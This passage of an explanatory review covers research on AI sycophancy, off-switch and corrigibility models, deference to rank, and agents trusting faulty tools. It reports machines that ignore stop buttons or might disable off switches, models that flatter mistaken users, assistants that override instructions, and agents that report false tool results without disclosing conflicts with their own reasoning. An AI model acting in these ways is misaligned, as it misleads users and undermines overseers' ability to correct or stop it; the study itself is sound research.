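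These results show when sycophancy appeared, but not whether the training signal was at fault. Example answers can be wrong, just as ratings can, and a model can learn to agree with mistaken users by imitating an assistant that does. Many of the examples in these models' fine-tuning data came from larger AI systems that had themselves been through preference training, so the models may have learned the raters' bias indirectly. In the preference data, the preferred answers were also more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal activity.

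The results also don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theory, which is about how preference training changes a model's behaviour, not where that behaviour came from. The theory allows for changes in both directions. If the reward favours agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, the average change could easily be small. All three of Yang and colleagues' models have only three to eight billion parameters, so the balance may differ in commercial assistants.

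Results for OLMo 3 hint at misgeneralization. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by almost 12 percentage points, in a final stage of training that followed preference training and used rewards that a program can verify. If those rewards were correct, the model wasn't rewarded for echoing opinions. But this result comes from one model on one test, and Yang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

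Checking what the feedback rewarded when users were wrong would provide better evidence. If it favoured correcting them and the trained model still agrees with mistaken users, the model either wrongly generalized the habit from other cases or kept it from an earlier stage of training.

Researchers could go further by training copies of one model with feedback that always rewards the truth, varying only the share of users who are mistaken, say from 1% to 50%. If the copies trained with the fewest mistaken users later agreed with such users most, that would show that misgeneralization alone can cause the habit. Keeping the share fixed and biasing the ratings would show how much misspecification contributes. The two explanations also predict different patterns across subjects. A misgeneralized habit should be strongest on subjects where users in training were nearly always right, such as their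 own circumstances, while a habit that raters rewarded should be strongest where raters share the misconception or dislike seeing someone corrected.

For now, misspecification better explains the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI knows which signals it added and blames their combined effect. For most other assistants, both causes may contribute.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to lower the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the worked example, the penalty is one unit, which cancels the bonus and keeps the chance of agreeing at 0.30. They proved that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

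To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and they need to know during training which users are wrong. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the assistant will learn to exploit them, perhaps by using careful emphasis to endorse a claim without saying that it is true. The penalty also only returns agreement to its level before preference training, so if Yang and colleagues' results hold for larger models, most of the sycophancy would remain.

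In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried a reward that can be calculated without knowing the right answer. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times and each time predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common among the 64 than the predictions implied. If 60% of the answers are "true" and the typical prediction was 50%, "true" gets a bonus of 0.18 and "false" gets a penalty of 0.22. More accurate predictions also increase the reward.

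The method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, comes from survey research. People who hold a belief tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so the average prediction is lower than the belief's real frequency. An answer that only repeats the user's opinion reveals nothing about what the respondent believes. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that in large groups, and under certain assumptions about the model, honest answers receive a higher average reward than sycophantic ones. They did not prove that training on this reward must reduce sycophancy.

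Adding a user's opinion to the question changed 23% of SmolLM3's answers before this training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The same training made little difference to three of the other four models, one of which already had little sycophancy. It also took about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on examples in which the user's opinion is uncorrelated with the right answer. With that simpler method, only 1% of answers changed, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

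One of Mytsyk and colleagues' failed runs shows why researchers should measure accuracy as well as deference to users. When they stopped rewarding accurate predictions, the model began to give the same answer to every question. In the prompt format used for training, its answers then almost never changed with the user's opinion, but only about half of them were right.

Some remedies need no training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. This method requires extra reasoning before each answer.

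AI systems can also search for remedies. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain small models. To reduce sycophancy, they retrained Qwen3.5-2B for about half an hour per attempt. Nearly all their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

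The agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced human researchers, and it also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on a larger model. However, the humans had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of many attempts. Much of the sycophancy also remained. Chen and colleagues ran two comparisons to see which parts of the set-up mattered, and in these the complete teams closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

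Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Those checks would not detect a model that had started to reject valid corrections from users.

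## When should an assistant follow an instruction it thinks is mistaken?

If the choice belongs to the user and a mistake would be minor, the assistant should normally explain its doubts and then do as the user asks. If a mistake would be serious or permanent, it should wait for a reply before acting, and if the instruction would seriously harm someone else, it should refuse. Instructions to stop need a stricter rule, because an assistant that stops only when it agrees will carry on when its judgment is wrong.

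An instruction is both evidence of what the user wants and an exercise of their right to choose, unlike a factual claim such as when a museum closes. The mathematical work on obedience is mostly about the evidence, specifically how much a machine that exists to help someone can learn from that person's orders.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person it works for would want it. The machine can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

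Suppose an assistant could buy a non-refundable ticket. The purchase is worth 10 to users who want the ticket and −10 to users who don't, and not buying is worth 0. If the assistant is 70% sure that the user wants it, buying at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If it asks first and the user always answers correctly, it buys only when the user wants the ticket, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Asking therefore adds 3, but it adds less if the assistant is more certain or the user sometimes answers wrongly.

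| How sure the assistant is | Buy at once | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs 10% of the time | Ask a user who errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

With these payoffs, the assistant does better by asking whenever the user is less likely than it is to be wrong, which is "copy when uncertain" applied to a decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never loses by waiting for a decision from a person who never errs, and that it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This holds only because the person's choice depends on what is good for them. An off switch triggered at random would give the machine no information about the action, so the machine would have no reason to preserve it.

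A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an assistant that is 95% sure it is right will also calculate that it should ignore a user who is wrong 10% of the time, even if its confidence is unjustified.

The harm a mistake would do also matters. If an unwanted ticket costs the user 100 instead of 10, the same assistant's expected payoff is 4.5 from buying at once and about 8 from asking the user who errs 10% of the time. Even an assistant that is rarely wrong therefore has good reason to ask before deleting someone's files.

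In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, making the machine more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by adding uncertainty. The game also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

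### Obeying, or working out what the person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever best fits that estimate. The paper proves that if the second robot's assumptions are correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better unless the person always gives the best possible order. When the person errs more, the second robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it takes longer to learn because the orders are less informative.

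The robot can do better than always obeying only if it sometimes disobeys, which is risky if its model of the person is wrong. Suppose a user gives 100 instructions, 20 of them mistaken, and the assistant overrides 15. If 12 of those 15 were mistaken and the assistant does the right thing instead, 89 instructions turn out well, compared with 80 if it always obeyed. If only six of the 15 were mistaken, 77 turn out well.

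Milli and colleagues produced this reversal by omitting some of the things the person cared about from the robot's model. For example, an assistant might assume that travellers want only to save time and money. A user who is afraid of flying asks for a train that is slower and more expensive than the flight. Neither concern can explain the request, so the assistant treats it as a slip and books the flight. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too much and could do worse than the obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the obedient robot.

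Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each one. If its model fails to explain too many of them, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This raised the scores of robots whose models were missing features without lowering the others' scores. They advised building robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

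Even an assistant with a correct model may be unable to tell what a person wants. Suppose a user is equally likely to want the cheaper of two trains or to have no preference, and picks the cheaper one. Someone who wanted it would always pick it, and someone indifferent would pick it half the time, so the assistant can be only 67% sure that price matters to the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a choice leaves this kind of doubt whenever it is also optimal for another goal, however rational the person is.

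### When the machine doesn't know that it is faulty

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even if it has an incentive to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The off-switch game suggests that uncertainty about what people want could make a machine corrigible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that this fails if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things.

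In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The machine has no information at first about which case applies, and would normally get it from the person's instructions. But one machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. It therefore rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, and no instruction can change its choice. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than they could gain from the other games. A stop button doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that ignoring it will do the person more good.

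Forcing the machine to stop on command lets the person earn 0.9 on average, provided the machine can't avoid situations where the button works. If it can, the faulty machine avoids them. Rewarding the machine for stopping doesn't solve this either. A large reward makes sound machines stop too, and a reward that exactly offsets what the machine would lose leaves it so nearly indifferent that it will avoid the button for the slightest benefit.

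Carey also found a case that defeats Milli and colleagues' safeguard. A machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one sees the person always choosing what looks like the same action, so its model passes the check perfectly, and the machine then keeps choosing the bad action. Carey therefore recommended a way to stop the machine that doesn't depend on its estimate of what people want. This would be a small, separately verified module that works even when everything else about the machine is wrong, and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

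### Superiors and subordinates

Language models respond to rank, though they don't calculate the value of obedience in this way. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested six models by having pairs of AI agents play people of different status, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher. In one test, an agent tried to change the other's opinion. In another, it made a request that the other should refuse, though some of these requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. A GPT-5 model judged whether the other agent gave way.

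| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

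Superiors did better in every comparison, although the differences were small and human annotators agreed with the judge in only about 80% of cases. The effect was strongest early in a conversation. Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that the models are copying what happens in real conversations between people. If so, the models learned this deference from the data and needed no reward to learn it. But a model that plays a teacher realistically ought to defer to the principal sometimes, so we can't tell from these results how far the same model would obey a real user who claimed to be in charge.

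Vijjini and colleagues also told the models to show no such bias. Superiors then persuaded GPT-5 in 1.8% of attempts, and subordinates in 1.6%. The effect of rank nearly disappeared, but only because almost every attempt failed, presumably including those with good arguments. The same instruction lowered persuasion rates for the two smallest models by only about a quarter.

### What developers ask for

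OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The version of October 29, 2026 starts from faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

The Spec also covers users who seem to be making a mistake. According to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to reflect, and raise these points where appropriate. But the model shouldn't treat its forecast of what users would decide as their decision. So a model may infer a user's preferences, as Milli and colleagues' robot does, in order to warn the user but not to overrule them.

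Suppose the assistant questions the 15 doubtful instructions in the example of 100 instead of overriding them, and the user accepts two thirds of the sound warnings and none of the unsound ones. With the good model, 88 instructions turn out well, one fewer than with overriding. With the poor model, 84 turn out well, compared with 77 with overriding. Warnings are therefore safer when nobody knows how good the model is, as long as users can tell which ones to ignore. With the poor model, a user who accepted more than 44% of the unsound warnings would be better off with an assistant that always obeyed.

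The rule is stricter for correction and shutdown. The Spec requires models to support both, and to report disagreements rather than act on them. It also forbids them to get around restrictions by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Microsoft's draft code, published on September 14, 2026, has a similar emphasis. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as setting behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it runs to 37 pages and aims to keep people in meaningful control.

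Neither document shows what models do. Microsoft intends its code to guide models from 2027, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several principles would support. That would be a serious weakness in training material, because a model could learn the right answers from the wrong principle.

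### One habit or two?

Developers want assistants that resist false claims but accept correction, and training for either might weaken the other. An assistant rewarded for standing firm when users dispute its correct answers could learn to stand firm only when users are wrong or whenever they object, since both behaviors fit the training. If it learned the second, it might also resist a valid correction or a request to stop. An assistant trained to accept every correction may instead learn to do whatever anyone in authority asks.

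People disagree about whether too much obedience or too little is the greater risk. Milli and colleagues advised erring towards obedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that disobedience can be a form of cooperation when inferred human preferences guide it, but also warns that highly autonomous systems with the wrong values could do irreversible harm. Treating instructions to stop differently from instructions to act resolves part of the conflict. Stopping usually does little harm and can be reversed (a machine halfway through operating on a patient is an exception), so an assistant can accept almost any authorised request to stop while still refusing harmful tasks. Whether training can teach this distinction depends partly on whether deference about facts and deference about actions are the same habit.

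Some evidence suggests that deferring on facts and complying with instructions go together. In Vijjini and colleagues' results, the models that were easier to persuade also complied with more harmful requests. Across the six models, the two rates correlate at 0.97 when the speaker is a subordinate and 0.89 when it is a superior, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But six models is a very small sample, and better general training could lower both rates even if no shared habit links them. Botas and colleagues found that all 18 of their models deferred more on facts when the user assigned a task, which also suggests some connection.

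Other results suggest that the effects of rank on persuasion and compliance are at least partly separate. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.13. In the Mistral family, the effect on compliance disappeared in the larger model, while the effect on persuasion fell only from 4.1 to 3.3 percentage points. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that agents with expert or widely admired roles influenced other agents more than those with formal authority did. However, the agents in that experiment were evaluating answers, where expertise ought to count for more than rank.

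None of these experiments trained one kind of deference and then measured the other. Researchers could do this by training one copy of a model to resist false claims and another to accept corrections, then testing both copies and the original on false claims, valid corrections, requests to stop and harmful instructions. If resisting false claims is a separate habit, the first copy should accept valid corrections and requests to stop as readily as the original. If accepting correction is separate from general obedience, the second copy should refuse harmful instructions as often as the original.

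## Why do agents believe tools that return wrong answers?

Tools are usually right, so trusting them is a reasonable default, especially on questions the agent can't answer alone. But agents also pass on false results that contradict what they know, sometimes after working out the correct answer themselves, and they rarely tell the user about the conflict.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model can't search the web or run a program by itself. When it works as an agent, its instructions list the tools it may use. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the search tool followed by a query. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or its answer. It receives only the result, so it can't distinguish a current web page from an outdated one, or a working calculator from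 a broken one, unless something in the text reveals the problem.

Training gives models little practice at noticing when a tool is wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that common methods for building tool-using agents, and the benchmarks that test them, assume a tool's response is accurate. According to *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (2025), earlier work optimised these models only for completing tasks and reaching correct solutions. When the tools work, that goal rewards following them and hardly ever rewards doubt. Yang and colleagues, who ran the Laika test, gave six models arithmetic problems and a working code executor, a tool that runs programs the model writes. The models got 99.8% of the answers right, so a more sceptical agent could have gained almost nothing.

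### Three tools with altered results

Yang and colleagues then measured what agents do when tools are wrong. They tested 14 models with three tools. They let each tool work normally, then changed the part of its result that mattered.

In the first task, the agents wrote their own web search queries to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible false answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. In the second task, the agents summarised papers and novels using a sub-agent, a second AI system that reads a document and reports back. Each report contained one false main claim, for example that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In the third task, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor. Software multiplied or divided every number in the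 output by a factor of at most two, and reversed its sign half the time.

The adoption rate is how often an agent's final answer contained the false result. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the agent had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
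| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer adopted 5% of false results and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60%, although both solved about 93% of the problems unaided. No model resisted all three tools, since even Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant in the search task, adopted 41% of the false answers there.

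Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6). The models adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases, with override rates of 33% to 40%. That is better than the average of the 14 models, but the test used only 90 questions, so the figures are rough.

Agents notice some errors. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. With the code executor, agents adopted 56% of false results that had the right sign and 15% of those that had the wrong sign. They also adopted fewer false sums than false logarithms, which are harder to check without the tool. In this respect agents resemble the critical learners in models of cultural evolution, but they catch mainly obvious mistakes.

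Errors do more damage when a task combines tools. Six of the models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% of these tasks right with working tools, but between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

### The same false number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six models the same kinds of false information in a message from the user and, in another version, under a heading that marked it as context. The table shows the adoption rates.

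| False information about | From a tool | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question (web search) | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| A document (sub-agent) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| An arithmetic problem (code executor) | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether the information came from a tool or from the user made little difference for facts and documents, but a large one for arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 49% of the false numbers from the code executor and none of those from the user.

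Some of this difference is sensible, because code executors almost never get arithmetic wrong and people often do. But the tool version also included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, which a model could take as an order to report whatever the tool returned. If so, the model was partly following an instruction as well as trusting the tool's answer. Rerunning the test with instructions that only mention the tool would show how much this matters.

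Another possible explanation is that a model still works out the problem when a user gives it a number, but leaves the work to the program when it has written one. It then has no answer of its own to compare with the program's result. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models had worked out the right number and still reported the wrong one.

### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

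Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Yang and colleagues examined this reasoning in cases where the model adopted a false result. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B adopted 355 false results from the code executor. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem in 312 of these cases and the correct value in 259, but it did not warn the user in any of them. The larger Qwen3-235B noted a conflict in 166 of 173 cases and warned the user in 12.

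(A "conflict" here could be a complaint about rounding or formatting, and a model may mention the correct value without believing it. For the GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning were available, so their lower rates in most tests may reflect what the summaries left out.)

Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning, and most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer. The required format left room for warnings, since it fixed only the last line of the answer. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) checked 120 answers in which smaller models had followed a wrong tool, and none acknowledged that the tool disagreed with the model's own earlier answer. People who judged what an assistant should do in such cases generally wanted it to point out the disagreement.

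An agent that sounds doubtful doesn't necessarily doubt its tools, either. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found that when misleading search results led an agent astray, it often sounded more uncertain but kept following them. In one model, more hedging after the first search was associated with failure rather than recovery. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents overconfident, while code interpreters can bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. That benefit presumably depends on the interpreter working correctly.

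Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error in three models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on cases where a model had accepted a result from the code executor, and it told true results from false ones almost perfectly. So the models had information about the error that their answers did not use. (The classifier learned from labelled examples, so this doesn't show that the models themselves treated the results as suspect.)

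### A classifier that agents almost always followed

Researchers supplied the false results in these experiments, but *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) used a tool that made its own mistakes. Agents had to sort research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, which classifies a paper using information about it and the papers linked to it by citations. The network works best when linked papers are about the same subject.

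The table shows how often each method was right. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. In a separate version of the test, they could look up the subjects of linked papers but had no classifier.

| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent alone | Classifier alone | Agent with classifier | Agent with lookup | Agent agreed with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 97.6% |
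| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% | 99.2% |

Wang and Vemuri call the agent a parrot. Yet the classifier was much more accurate than the agent in every row, so an agent choosing only between the two would usually have done well to follow it. The agent's mistake was to ignore other evidence. It could also have asked the tool for a score indicating how likely the classifier was to be wrong about that paper. It had up to six calls per question, but in 83% of cases it asked for the classification and nothing else. (The experiment doesn't show how much this score would have helped.)

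To estimate how much accuracy the agent lost by deferring, Wang and Vemuri calculated how often at least one version of the agent found the right answer. This was 12 to 22 percentage points more often than the agent with the classifier did. This gap overstates what that agent could have gained by thinking harder, because picking the best version each time requires knowing the right answer, and one version had a lookup tool that the agent with the classifier didn't have.

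They then tried a simple rule that used the lookup version when the linked papers mostly agreed and the classifier otherwise. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for papers in the bottom row but fell for the others, lowering overall accuracy from 48.1% to 47.5%. Using four signals available at the time of the decision, such as the classifier's confidence, they estimated that even a good rule could capture only a sixth to a third of the perfect judge's advantage. Some bad deference may be unavoidable because the agent can see nothing that distinguishes the tool's wrong answers from its right ones.

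Agreement with the classifier rose with model size, averaging 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% for one with 3 billion and 98% for one with 7 billion. An even smaller model could barely use the tool. Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not benefit from disagreeing, since it was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier.

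All of these models are from the Qwen family, are small by current standards, and were prompted to consult tools before answering. Two models of similar size from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the classifier only 53% and 60% of the time, so the near-total agreement may be partly peculiar to Qwen. Mistral and OLMo too lost accuracy by disagreeing.

In Yang and colleagues' search test, larger models generally adopted fewer false results. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 adopted 66% of them, compared with 79% for the 12-billion version. This need not conflict with Wang and Vemuri's finding, which counted agreement with both right and wrong outputs on a task where the agents knew little and the larger models were better at using the tool. Yang and colleagues counted only false results, many of them on questions the larger models could answer themselves. Greater size may first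 help a model follow a tool and later give it the knowledge to disagree. With the code executor, though, the larger GPT-OSS model adopted slightly more false results than the smaller one.

### Sensible default or misgeneralized trust?

A model can make a good decision and still give up a correct answer, because it can't be sure which of its answers are correct. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and a tool is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the tool is right about two thirds of the time, so the model should follow it. If the model is instead right 99% of the time, it should keep its own answer, which will be right in 83% of disagreements.

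An override therefore shows that the agent could answer correctly, but not that switching was unreasonable. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using only a sub-agent's report. The override rate was 92%, but without the report the agents were right only 40% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Many of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess for a report from a sub-agent that has read the document.

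The override rate is more informative when we compare it across situations. If trusting tools is a sensible default, an agent should trust them less when it has good reason to prefer its own answer. This happened to some extent in the search test, where the averages imply that the 14 models adopted roughly 80% of false results on questions they couldn't reliably answer alone, compared with 56% on questions they could.

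Varlamov and colleagues found less sign of this in four older models with seven to nine billion parameters. They determined separately whether the model and the tool were right. When only the tool was right, the models followed it in 86% to 93% of cases. When only the model was right, they kept their answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, the models repeated the tool's answer in 78% to 86% of cases. So they accepted the tool's answer at much the same rate whether or not their own answer was right. These models had to guess when they didn't know an answer, so some of the correct answers they gave up were lucky guesses.

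(Such rates also depend on wording. Rephrasing the instructions changed how often a single model kept its correct answers by 7 to 15 percentage points, as much as most differences between models. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) likewise found that models can lean towards either their own memory or the tool, depending on the conditions.)

Models should also trust a tool less when it has no particular advantage. Web search is most useful for facts that change, because a model's memory may be out of date. It has no such advantage for fixed facts, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. Yet the override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for facts that change fast. The models adopted more false results overall for fast-changing facts, but mainly because they knew fewer of the answers.

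How much this uniform trust costs depends on how often tools fail. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that got reliable results, misleading results or no information at all from their tools, keeping everything else the same. If a tool misleads the agent throughout some questions and works properly on the rest, we can calculate how often it must fail before the agent would be better off with no information:

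break-even failure rate = (reliable score − score with no information) / (reliable score − misleading score)

| Model and task | Reliable results | No information | Misleading results | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
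| GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |

By this measure, following tools is a good policy as long as they mislead on fewer than about a fifth of questions. But the margin shrinks as the agent comes to know more, because it gains less from a good tool and has more to lose from a bad one. GPT-4o could answer many of the multi-step questions from memory, yet it scored even lower than Qwen when the tool misled it. A developer who gives a better model the same tools may therefore make it more vulnerable without changing how much it trusts them. (A single bad result did much less harm. When only the first search misled Qwen and later ones were reliable, its score recovered to 39.1.)

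Models can be suspicious of a source when a task prompts them to be. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, the seven models made 108 unnecessary checks in one type of task, and 61 of these couldn't have improved the outcome even if checking had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol also responded correctly in all 36 pairs of cases that tested whether it would change its reliance on a source only when the evidence warranted it. So at least one model can decide well when to rely on a source if the task states the odds and the costs.

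The evidence best fits the explanation that agents trust tools by default, which is sensible, but do so too uniformly. Ignorance can explain much of the adoption and some of the overrides, but not why models trust search as much on timeless facts as on changing ones, or why they report a number that contradicts their own reasoning without saying so. Misgeneralization would explain both, since an agent trained with working tools would rarely have had reason to learn when to distrust them. This remains a hypothesis because these experiments tested the models' behavior without examining what their training rewarded.

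### What prompts, labels and training achieved

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what to do when a tool's result conflicts with what it already knows. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions with six models. One told the agent to compare each result with its own knowledge, another to run a different check if the two conflicted, and the third to tell the user about any conflict. Each cell below gives how often the agent adopted false results, followed by its accuracy when the results were correct.

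| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100% |
| Check | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Tell the user | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Comparing usually reduced adoption of false results the most, but it also made agents doubt correct ones. It lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results from 91% to 72%. Checking was the better compromise, though it required extra tool calls and its benefit varied widely. It halved GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false code results but did not reduce Gemma's.

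Labels on the search results helped even less. Models instructed to take labels into account adopted 70.3% of false answers when the results were labeled "low reliability", compared with 74.9% for "high reliability" and 75.4% without a label. With numerical scores, the rate was 71.5% for a score of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. An agent that took a score of 0.10 literally would almost never give up an answer it was sure of. When the instructions didn't mention the labels, no label had a detectable effect.

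Further training could in principle teach agents when not to trust a tool. Yang and colleagues tried several methods on three open models. In the most direct test of the misgeneralization hypothesis, they rewarded only correct answers and gave the model false or partly false search results in half of the training cases. Adoption of wrong answers fell by 2.5 percentage points in one model and rose by 2.4 and 0.8 in the other two, all within the margin of error. This is some evidence against the idea that models only need to see a few bad tools. But the training used just 452 questions, and a model that doesn't know the answer will rarely be rewarded for resisting the tool.

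Other methods had clearer drawbacks. Training on examples of successful tool use, including some where the model did not adopt a false result, lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by nine points when the tool was correct and raised its adoption of false results by ten. Training on pairs of responses, with the one that did not adopt the false result marked as better, reduced adoption in all three models, but by less than five points.

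Varlamov and colleagues had more success, but only with some models. They trained on a balanced mixture of right and wrong tool results and tested the models on new questions. When the tool was wrong, Gemma 2 kept its correct answers 17 percentage points more often than before training. It also followed correct tools 5.6 points more often, so it had become better at telling right results from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 kept its correct answers 14 points more often, with no detectable drop in how often it followed correct tools. Mistral kept its correct answers 42 points more often but followed correct tools 28 points less, which is closer to general distrust. Qwen2.5 became more deferential. After training, Gemma still gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers when the tool was wrong.

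A model should usually decline to answer if its tool returns an error message and it has no answer of its own. In their results, 19 of 20 combinations of model and remedy, including prompts as well as training, made models less willing to decline after a tool error or when a question had no answer. A test that used only false results would miss this. Mistral declined after 74% of tool errors before training, but after only 16% once it was trained on examples of good answers.

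Another option is to change a model's internal activity directly. Yang and colleagues calculated how this activity differed between false and correct code results, then added some of that difference while the model worked. A small amount reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when the results were false from 23% to 29%. A large amount reduced adoption to 3%, but the model was then right only 10% of the time when the tool was correct. In two other models, small amounts improved accuracy little or not at all.

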